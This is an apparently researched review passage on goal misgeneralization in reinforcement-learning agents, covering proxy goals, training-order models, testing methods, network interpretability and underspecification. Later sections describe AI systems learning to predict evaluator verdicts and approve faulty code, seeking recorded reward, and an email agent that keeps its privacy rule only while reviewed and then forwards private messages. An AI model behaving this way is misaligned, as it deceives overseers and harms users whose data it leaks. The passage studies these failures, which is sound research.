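
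### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. If φ lists which of the ten colours and shapes an object has, the agent's value for that object is

v = φ · S*w*

The matrix S, which is the same for every agent, determines how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v), where v is the value the agent gives the object, so a higher value makes success more likely.

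For each training stage, the simulation adjusts *w* to make the agent reach the goal more often, with a term weighted by τ that keeps its behaviour somewhat random. With only the goal object in the maze, the value of the goal rises until it reaches 1/τ. If the stage starts from *w*₀ and the goal has features φ_g, the numbers end up at

*w* = *w*₀ + [(1/τ − φ_g · S*w*₀) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g

The numerator is the goal's full value minus its value when the stage begins. If earlier training has already given the goal its full value, the numerator is 0 and the agent learns nothing more. Under the formula, *w* changes only in the direction of the current goal's features, so earlier preferences can survive.

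Both effects appear in a simplified case where all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
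| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 0.5, so a red cross starts halfway to its target. Training on the red cross adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Reversing the training order swaps the values of the two shapes. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the order makes no difference.

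In Brown and Young's fitted version of S, features differ in how easily agents learn them. Starting from zero, training on a red cross would put about two thirds of the goal's value on its shape, while training on a red diamond would put about 56% on its colour. This matches how the two agents described above behaved, but the fit included them, so it is not an independent prediction.

The model has 57 parameters, fitted to 298 agents. Some of these agents had trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. Brown and Young compared the model with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. The table shows how often each of the three correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The last column leaves out episodes where the agent reached neither.

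| Version | All episodes | Only episodes that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Ignores earlier stages | 77.28% | 71.69% |

These figures come from the agents Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's error barely rose when they tested it on training histories left out of the fit. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents far better than guessing did.

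The model explained about 10 percentage points less of the variation when it left out the earlier stage, but less than one point less when it left out only the order. So the earlier training mattered a great deal, but its order explained little of the variation. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

Order could still matter a lot in particular cases. Suppose designers train an agent on the standard corridor, with a yellow coin at the right-hand end, and later switch to red coins at the same end. An agent that always goes right still earns every reward, so the second stage gives it no reason to learn about coins. Two training programmes with the same levels, and so the same coverage, can therefore produce agents with different goals if the order differs. Designers have more reason to mix in distinguishing levels from the start than to add them after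 the agent has learned a proxy, though these experiments did not compare the two approaches.

The model has been accurate in only one kind of maze, with one network and one training algorithm. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals. It makes the same prediction for every random seed, so it could not have identified the one agent in 512 that behaved differently. Designers would have to train many agents on their own task to fit S before they could use the model.

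### A proxy that pays off sooner

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents also tend to learn proxies that are less sparse than the intended goal, meaning that the agents make progress on them more often. For example, keys were scarce in the training mazes of their keys-and-chests game, so a policy of collecting every key and sometimes visiting chests earned a high reward.

In the test mazes, the agent hoarded spare keys. It also sometimes tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening chests. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have no use for keys that can never open anything, so this agent seems to have been pursuing keys for their own sake.

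The agent was never rewarded for collecting keys, so the proxy must have gained its advantage indirectly. The critic probably learned that picking up a key makes a later reward more likely. Its estimate would rise as soon as the agent collected a key, and the actor would learn from that immediate signal to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation, or whether the density of the proxy mattered more than its simplicity, since keys may also have been easier to learn for other reasons.

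They compare the result to human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, which in the past tended to lead to descendants and gave much more frequent feedback. They also cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. If so, learning a proxy goal may work best with the experience available, and the proxy becomes a problem only when pursuing it no longer achieves the true goal.

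### Simple policies first

In the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two participants in an AI alignment summer school guessed that training usually finds the simplest goal that works. They reasoned that a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to reach one of them. They had not tested the idea, and a reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

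Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed a theory that combines the two ideas. They measure a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ. For small *x*, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret is within *x* of the trained network's is roughly proportional to *x* raised to the power λ. When λ is small, many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the policy is simple in the sense that its parameters don't have to be set precisely.

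To estimate λ, the researchers take a random walk through parameter space near the trained parameters and measure how much the regret rises on average. A larger rise means a higher λ.

Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those with low regret as it sees more episodes. After *n* episodes, the learner favours the region of parameters with the lowest value of

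F = *n*G + λ log *n*

Here G is the average regret in that region. Both terms grow with *n*, but the regret term grows faster. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win early on, and a complex policy with low regret wins later. If the complex policy has a coefficient higher by Δλ and a regret lower by ΔG, the learner switches at the number of episodes *n*\* that satisfies

*n*\* / log *n*\* = Δλ / ΔG

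Ordinary training adjusts one network step by step, so it need not follow this formula. Elliott and colleagues use the theory to predict that regret in ordinary training will fall in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, and that λ will rise at each drop.

### How long the corner goal lasts

Elliott and colleagues tested the predictions on a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese-in-the-corner task. The mouse moves on an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. The cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in a share α of the levels, and is in the top-left corner in the rest. Each extra step the mouse takes multiplies the reward by γ, so a lower γ penalizes delay more. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate regret exactly.

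Training typically went through three plateaus. The table gives the average estimate of λ in each, from 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Plateau | What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Third | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

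Each sudden drop in regret came with a rapid rise in the estimated λ, as predicted. The network's overall parameter size rose steadily, so the jumps in λ did not simply reflect larger weights.

The mice on the first two plateaus had wrong goals by the designers' standards, even though the cheese was placed at random in 60% of their training levels. A mouse on the second plateau can collect the cheese only if it lies above the mouse, to its left, or both. By a count of the positions, this is true in about 29% of the levels with random placement, so the mouse misses the cheese in about 42% of all levels. The proxy still lasted for a long stretch of training, and Elliott and colleagues point out that a designer who stopped then would have had a corner-seeking agent. A preference for simplicity made the wrong goals come first here, though some people expect it to rule out strange goals.

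With so many distinguishing levels, the designer would at least notice the problem, because missing 42% of the cheese lowers the average return a lot. If α were much smaller, the problem would go unnoticed.

Elliott and colleagues varied α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. Their fit for the number of training steps before the mouse moved from the first plateau to the second is

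steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delayed this change by about 200 steps, and raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delayed it by about 1,000. The delay makes sense because the main improvement at the second plateau is that the mouse reaches the corner more directly. A more direct route matters less when fewer levels have the cheese in the corner or when taking longer reduces the reward only slightly.

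With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mice skipped the second plateau and went straight from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. Including more levels with randomly placed cheese can therefore remove one wrong goal from the sequence without shortening the stage before it. The mouse seeks the corner permanently when α = 0 and has no reason to favour it when α = 1.

Elliott and colleagues did not test the small shares of distinguishing levels at which Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept the wrong goal, but their formula suggests when agents would switch goals at those shares. A corner-seeking mouse loses reward only in the levels with randomly placed cheese, so ΔG is proportional to α. The λ estimates above give a Δλ of about 200, and the mouse loses an average of about 0.6 in each of these levels. If these figures stayed the same as α changed, the mouse would switch to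 seeking the cheese after about 35,000 episodes at α = 0.1 and about 5 million at α = 0.001, which is about 150 times as many.

These numbers illustrate the trend and do not predict real training times. Elliott and colleagues stress that nobody has worked out how the idealised learner relates to gradient-based training. Their formula also needs a technical condition, which they prove for optimal policies but which would have to be checked for the suboptimal policies on the first two plateaus. The trend does fit the dish task, where longer training helped less when distinguishing levels were rarer.

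On this account, more training might still replace a proxy that has survived so far. Brown and Young similarly speculate that much longer training could weaken the influence of early goals. But a designer with a limited budget cannot rely on this. Also, if no level distinguishes the goals, ΔG is 0 and the formula gives no point at which training would replace a simpler proxy.

The local learning coefficient may also reveal a change of goal that does not affect reward on the levels used for the estimate. Elliott and colleagues estimated it again using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where seeking the corner and seeking the cheese both have zero regret. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when the mouse switched between these goals. These estimates varied much more within and between runs than those from the full mixture of levels, so they are not yet a reliable way to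 tell which goal an agent has learned.

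## Testing whether a wrong goal is gone or has only changed

An agent pursuing a proxy goal earns nearly full reward on the training levels, so designers cannot tell from the training reward whether an agent still pursues one. They have to test the agent on levels different from those it trained on. The choice of test levels matters, because training can replace one proxy with another. For example, a maze agent that has switched from heading for the corner to searching the region around it would pass any test that kept the cheese in that region.

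### A test in four steps

The experiments in the previous sections suggest a procedure:

1. List what the level generator held fixed during training, and vary one item at a time.
2. Score the agent separately on the intended goal and on each proxy that the designers can name.
3. Compare these scores with those of an agent that ignores the intended goal.
4. Repeat the test on several agents that differ only in their random seed.

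An experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates why it helps to vary one item at a time. They took an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot sometimes accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went to an incorrect sphere next, the agent kept following it, even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting, and did far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

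Testing with a new partner showed that the agent had a wrong goal. If the view had been flipped at the same time, the agent would probably just have got stuck, because it lacked the skill to handle the flipped view, and a tester would have learned nothing about its goal.

For the second step, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their mouse agents on a proxy goal but never used this score in training. The mouse earned 1 for reaching the corner in one task and the dish in another. The proxy in the keys-and-chests task is hard to write as a reward, so they measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. A mouse could open at most three chests in the test mazes, so carrying more than three keys was a sign of hoarding. The two scores together allow four readings.

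| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal on these levels |
| Low | High | The agent pursues this proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent lacks skill, or it pursues a goal that nobody listed |
| High | High | These levels do not separate the two goals |

A proxy that has changed during training is likely to produce two low scores. Lack of skill can also produce them, so testers can check the agent on ordinary levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. In the two cheese tasks, every agent did well on these levels. In the keys-and-chests task, agents trained only on mazes with many keys did badly in mazes with many chests, which they had never seen. Training only on distinguishing levels had therefore corrected their goal but left them less skilled elsewhere.

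The definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use suggests another check. It requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn to do the task well with much less training than it would need from scratch. A tester could therefore train a failing agent briefly on the new levels and see how quickly it recovers.

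The third step matters because an agent can reach the goal by accident. To check for this, Langosco and colleagues used the calculated miss rate of an agent that cannot see the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, which barely changed their agent's reward.

Designers may also want to know whether an agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a comparison with the best possible performance, such as regret, cannot separate a harmful agent from one that falls short. They propose comparing the agent with the baseline value, which is the value obtained if nobody deploys it. For example, an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun and the agent that followed the misleading bot both have high regret. The first earns 0, the same as leaving the game alone, but the second collected a large negative reward when doing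 nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The fourth step requires more seeds if the designers need to catch rarer failures, since an unusual goal may appear in only one agent out of several hundred.

### Mapping success by position

An average score can hide a wrong goal that has changed but not gone away. A mouse that collects the cheese in 90% of test mazes might succeed nine times out of ten wherever the cheese is, or it might always fail when the cheese is in a few particular positions.

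Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped these differences for the corner task. They used 122 versions of one maze, one for each square that could hold the cheese, and kept the walls and the mouse's starting position the same. They ran each agent for 512 steps in every version and coloured the cheese's square according to the average return. The resulting map shows where the agent finds the cheese.

The area of success generally grew when the training mixture contained more distinguishing levels and when the training method was better at finding and replaying them. It did not always cover the whole maze, and some agents still failed in certain positions. An agent that failed in 12 of the 122 positions would still average about 90%.

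The shape of the area also matters. A mouse that always heads for the corner will collect any cheese that lies on its route, so success along that route is weak evidence that it seeks cheese. Success in squares far from both the route and the corner is much better evidence.

The maps record only the score for the intended goal, so they do not explain a blind spot. When the cheese is in a blind spot, the mouse may go to the corner or it may wander. A second map showing the proxy score would distinguish these cases.

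The maps also come from a single wall layout and from the first of eight seeds. An episode lasts up to 128 steps, so where the mouse never finds the cheese, the square's colour is based on only about four episodes. This is enough to see a general pattern, but ruling out a particular blind spot would take more episodes, layouts and agents.

### Varying the length of an episode

Level generators control where things are, but designers also choose the episode length. In the monster game of Shah and colleagues, the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. More starting layouts would probably not have helped, since episodes would still have ended before the monsters were gone.

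The game's 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, each collision with a monster gives −1 unless the agent has a shield, and picking up a shield gives no reward.

Apples collected measure pursuit of the intended goal, and shields collected measure pursuit of the proxy. The agent trained on short episodes still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short episodes, from seeking shields only when monsters are present to always preferring shields, and they place this agent in the middle. Scoring its goal only as right or wrong would have hidden this intermediate position.

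Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes, of 100 or 200 steps, picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, so they had stopped seeking them. The agent trained on 100-step episodes had never experienced steps 101 to 200, but it had experienced a grid without monsters. This suggests that training needs to include the situations that arise later, but need not last as long as deployment.

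The short episodes contained some evidence about the goal, because the agent earned reward for eating apples and never for collecting shields. But preferring shields worked well enough when monsters were present that this evidence was not decisive.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, for at least 3 billion steps each. They discarded the best and the worst agent in each group and tested the other eight on 100 episodes. This gives a stable picture of the typical agent, but for a safety test it would be better to keep the worst agent, because an unusual goal is most likely to show up in that one.

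### Testing the actor and the critic separately

A tester with access to the network can use evidence besides behaviour. In an actor-critic agent, the critic outputs a number for any image, so the tester can change one thing in the image and see whether the number changes.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared CoinRun images with and without a visible coin. The coin had no significant effect on the critic's estimate at any stage of the level.

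Langosco and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though the coin, enemies and circular saws were occasionally prominent too. They conclude from this that the coin may have mattered somewhat. The two results are compatible, because the pixel method measures the effect of tiny changes to an image, whereas the first test measures the effect of removing the coin altogether. The first test more directly checks whether the critic values the coin.

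The actor's goal shows only in what it does, so it needed a different test. The test used the passable end wall, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases. If the cases were independent and the agent's true rate of stopping at the wall were above about 2.6%, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more stops. This is strong evidence about this agent, but little evidence about agents with other seeds.

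Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learned from the critic but ended up with a different wrong goal. They point out that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

An agent whose critic passes a test may have the wrong goal, because only the actor chooses actions in deployment. Testing the critic is still useful because it shows what signal the actor received during training. If the critic ignores the coin, the designer has a reason to look for levels missing from training before the actor fails.

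### Looking inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal inside the actor. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region.

They first tested the agent on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept only mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, which forced the agent to choose, and left out those with the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

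The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes on average, and its choices were partly predictable. A statistical model correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes the model had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would. The model used the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the straight-line and path distances from the point where the routes split to the cheese.

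The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the model accounted for the walking distance. Cheese that was close in a straight line seems to have attracted the agent even when walls made the route long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that the maze determines which one it follows. Over a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in other regions gave mostly consistent results.

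The result of a test for wrong goals can depend on how far the cheese is from the agent's route. A tester who tried only nearby cheese would conclude that the agent had learned the right goal, while one who tried only distant cheese might conclude the opposite.

They then examined the activations, which are the numbers the network calculates while processing an image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at how the channels changed when the cheese moved and found 11 that marked its location.

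To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels convey where the cheese is, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change little. Across 200 mazes, it changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore mostly convey the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests they carry some other information too.

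Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value, in one of the 11 channels, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. It was harder to steer the agent to locations far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other mechanisms for finding cheese that they did not identify.

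A second set of edits changed the whole stage at once. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from two versions of a maze whose top-right points were at different heights. They then added or subtracted these vectors while the agent chose its route in 100 mazes.

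| Edit | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, so the two goals seem to depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. But subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the corner goal.

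The result also differs from what Trinh and colleagues found in CoinRun, where the features of an agent trained on fixed coins did not seem to represent the coin at all. This is probably because the cheese moved around within its region during training, so locating it helped the maze agent earn reward, while the coin never moved. A representation of the intended goal is therefore a useful sign that the object mattered during training, but it does not show that the agent will pursue the object. The maze agent represented the cheese and still walked past it in many mazes.

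### The formal test and its limits

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an "agent" or a "device" better explains a path. In their grid experiment, an agent takes the shortest route to some square, and a device follows a fixed rule that depends only on what kind of square is in front of it. Both make a share ε of their moves at random, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

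The table gives their results on the 20-by-20 grid. The two middle columns give the path's negative log-probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the goal's old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
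| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the goal's old place and the path to its actual location both score 0.9999. The test separates competent from incompetent behaviour, and a tester needs the reward to tell a right goal from a wrong one. The same calculation can then suggest which wrong goal the agent has, by weighing each candidate R according to how well it explains the path τ:

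η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Simple rules generated all four kinds of path, so the experiment does not show how the test would perform on a trained network. Langosco and colleagues also note that dividing everything into agents and devices is restrictive, and that systems of several agents do not fit it naturally.

The verdict can also depend on how complicated the task is. Suppose the coin in the five-cell corridor is at the left end and the agent goes right twice. Allow two possible goals, the left end and the right end, and give each a prior weight of one half. An agent seeking the right end moves right with probability 1 − ε/2 at each step, and one seeking the left end does so with probability ε/2. Averaged over ε, the path has these probabilities:

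right end: ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)² dε = 7/12

left end: ∫₀¹ (ε/2)² dε = 1/12

The average of the two is 1/3. A device sees an empty cell ahead at both steps, and its rule for empty cells is equally likely to be "go left" or "go right". The calculation is the same, so its probability is also 1/3, and the test favors neither explanation. The definition requires the agent explanation to be better, so this failure would not count as goal misgeneralization, even though the agent went to the wrong end.

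On the larger grid, the test works because a device that detects only an empty square ahead has no information about when to turn. "Go right" in CoinRun falls between these cases. The rule is simple, but following it requires the agent to jump over gaps and avoid enemies. Whether this behavior counts as goal-directed would depend on which devices the tester allows.

The formula finds the single goal that best explains one path. For the maze agent, that goal would be the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so a tester would have to infer how the goal depends on the maze, which requires many more paths.

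### What past behaviour can predict

Every test described so far uses an agent's behaviour in some situations to predict what it will do in others. The prediction is safe only if all the goals that fit the observed behaviour would lead to the same action in the new situation. Shah and colleagues give a simple example from outside reinforcement learning.

A software assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice from two of her past choices. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night.

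| | Flight she took | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Price 7, no stops, night | Price 4, one stop, night; price 8, one stop, day |
| Second choice | Price 8, no stops, night | Price 5, one stop, night; price 7, one stop, day |

Writing c, s and n for the weights on price, stops and night, her choices imply three conditions:

3c ≥ s

n ≥ c + s

c + n ≥ s

Alice dislikes all three things. Her true weights, c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, satisfy the conditions, but so do c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The assistant happens to learn the second set, so on the next booking it chooses the available flight that Alice would like least.

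Adding the second and third conditions still gives n ≥ s, so every set of weights that fits Alice's choices ranks a non-stop night flight at least as high as a one-stop day flight at the same price. But we can't predict which of two non-stop flights she would prefer if they differ in price or time, because a strong enough dislike of stops explains both of her choices, whatever she thinks about price and time. Seeing a thousand more choices would not help if the flight she takes always has fewer stops than the others.

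A tester watching a trained agent is in the same situation as the assistant. If a CoinRun agent collects yellow coins in many positions, the tester has reason to predict that it will collect them in other positions, but no basis for predicting what it will do with a blue coin. Testers therefore learn most from levels where the remaining possible goals would lead to different actions, as in the passable-wall test.

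Even with carefully chosen levels, two assumptions remain. The assistant's method assumes that Alice applies the same weights to every flight, but the maze agent's choice between cheese and corner depended on the maze. Predicting behaviour from tests also assumes that the agent will act the same way in deployment, which may not hold if it can recognise a test.

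## Whether some goals stay undecided however broad training is

Designers could expose most of the proxies described so far by moving a coin or lengthening an episode. Some researchers argue that such changes cannot expose certain wrong goals. Their strongest claim is that these goals agree with the intended goal in every situation that training could ever include, and that a capable agent could still act on them after deployment.

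It is trivially true that for any set of training levels, some goal agrees with the intended one on all of them but differs elsewhere. If every training corridor has five cells, "collect the coin unless the corridor has six cells" is such a goal. But the same is true of image classification, where a classifier could label every training image correctly and still mislabel photographs taken on the Moon. This weaker claim therefore gives no reason to expect goals to misgeneralize more than image classifiers do.

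### Image classifiers have the same ambiguity

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found this ambiguity, which they call underspecification, in many kinds of model. Models that did about equally well on new data from the training distribution could behave very differently on other data.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts, but by the standard formula, 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first outbreak and under 5% at the peak of the second. More early counts would only make the estimate of 0.2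 more precise. Later counts would distinguish the two outbreaks, as would a medical study of how long patients stay infectious.

Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned one larger network, BiT, on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. BiT had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

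| Network | ImageNet | Heavily pixelated | Very low contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies were nearly interchangeable on ordinary images but not on altered ones. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. Broader pre-training raised accuracy everywhere, but the BiT copies still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones. All 30 came from the same pre-trained network, so the table probably understates how much separately trained networks would differ.

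Broader coverage worked for images despite this ambiguity. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added sketches and paintings to a training set, accuracy on renditions rose by 23 points. Someone who knows which pictures are missing can usually collect and label them. For some goals to stay undecided however broad training is, there must be gaps that nobody can fill this way.

### Broad training teaches competence whatever the goal

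Goals do differ from perceptual features in how often training tests them. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent's capabilities as roughly its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal as its grasp of the reward. Almost every CoinRun level tests capabilities, because an agent that misjudges jumps loses reward wherever there is a gap. Only levels with a moved coin test whether the agent pursues the coin.

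Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that, in almost all environments of a certain simple type, an agent that stays close to optimal under a wide range of changes must have learned a nearly accurate model of what causes what. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so broad training pushes agents with quite different goals towards the same model of the world without pushing them towards the same goal.

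Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward in that state. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures. But if the second is biased towards the wrong outcome, the agent will reach that outcome more reliably.

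For example, suppose an agent pursuing the wrong outcome reaches it in 30% of attempts and loses 10 points each time. Its expected loss is 3 points per attempt. If training on more varied levels raises its success rate to 90% without correcting its goal, the expected loss rises to 9 points. On ordinary levels, the same training would appear only to improve the agent's performance.

Ngo and colleagues argue this but did not test it. An experiment by Shah and colleagues is consistent with their argument, because the agent's skill at following a misleading bot made its result worse.

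They also expect agents to favour goals that consistently go along with reward across tasks. Training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental links between reward and other features, but some might remain. For instance, many real tasks require resources, so an agent repeatedly rewarded for acquiring them could come to seek them for their own sake. This proxy is hard to remove, but designers could in principle penalise it by adding tasks where hoarding resources loses reward, as the keys-and-chests levels did for keys.

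### Goals about the evaluator

An agent's goal might be to do whatever its evaluator will score highly. This goal and the intended goal call for the same behaviour when the feedback is correct. When the feedback is wrong, an agent with the intended goal loses reward, so levels with wrong feedback distinguish the two goals but favour the wrong one. No training level can penalise the agent for seeking a high score.

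Ngo and colleagues give the example of a goal to "maximize the numerical reward recorded by the human supervisor." They note that such a goal can develop even if the reward is correct, because directly influencing the feedback earns a high reward under any reward function.

Friedl and colleagues study this problem using the example of an AI system that learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training snippets. The system might learn to report its own best guess about the code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say, which they call being an evaluation simulator. After training, the system will have to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the two policies give different answers about that code.

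Their Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training. Write Y for whether the code is correct, E for the engineer's verdict and *o* for what the system observes. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, for some *o* in training,

argmax_y P(E = y | *o*) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | *o*)

The most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, so by the theorem every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. This is because the agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Its best answer is therefore always the most likely verdict, even when it has good evidence that the verdict will be wrong.

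A code snippet might have a fault that appears only under heavy load. If the system's evidence gives a 30% chance that the code is correct and a 90% chance that the engineer will approve it, answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9 and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1. Training therefore rewards the answer that is probably false.

Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer instead mislabels one snippet in ten at random, the chance of a "correct" label is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the system does best by answering "incorrect", which is also its honest answer.

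Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward on every training snippet. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. This follows from Lemma 1, with the engineer's verdict as the rival objective.

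Together, the theorems imply that designers risk getting an evaluation simulator if they leave out the snippets that the engineer would misjudge. If they add those snippets with the engineer's labels, an optimal agent is certain to be one. In this case, broadening the training set makes the result worse unless the labels also improve.

Engineers can improve the labels by subtly breaking working code and labelling it "incorrect", although a colleague reading it would approve it. Training on these snippets penalises an agent that predicts what a reader would think, but not one that predicts what label the training record contains. If natural faults look just like planted ones, the label-predicting agent will flag both, and its unintended goal does no harm. But if it can tell them apart, it may approve code with a natural fault, because nobody would have labelled that fault.

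The theorems matter most for tasks where people cannot check the answers. CoinRun's scoring program, by contrast, reads the coin's position directly from the game, so an agent that predicts the score correctly will go to the coin wherever it is. Theorem 5.1 also assumes a single decision that affects only the reward, and both theorems assume that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables.

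Systems other than agents have this difficulty too. The code checker is a kind of classifier, and an image classifier trained on people's labels could also learn to reproduce their mistakes.

### Goals that depend on whether anyone is scoring

A goal can also depend on a fact that never varies in training. Designers can vary some of these facts, such as the colour of the coin, but they cannot vary whether an episode is part of training, because that is true of every episode they train on.

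*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) centres on this question. It compares an agent that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when it estimates that someone is scoring its behaviour. In the paper's example, an email agent has a rule against disclosing the content of private messages. It discloses nothing while people review its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards some private messages to get a stalled negotiation moving.

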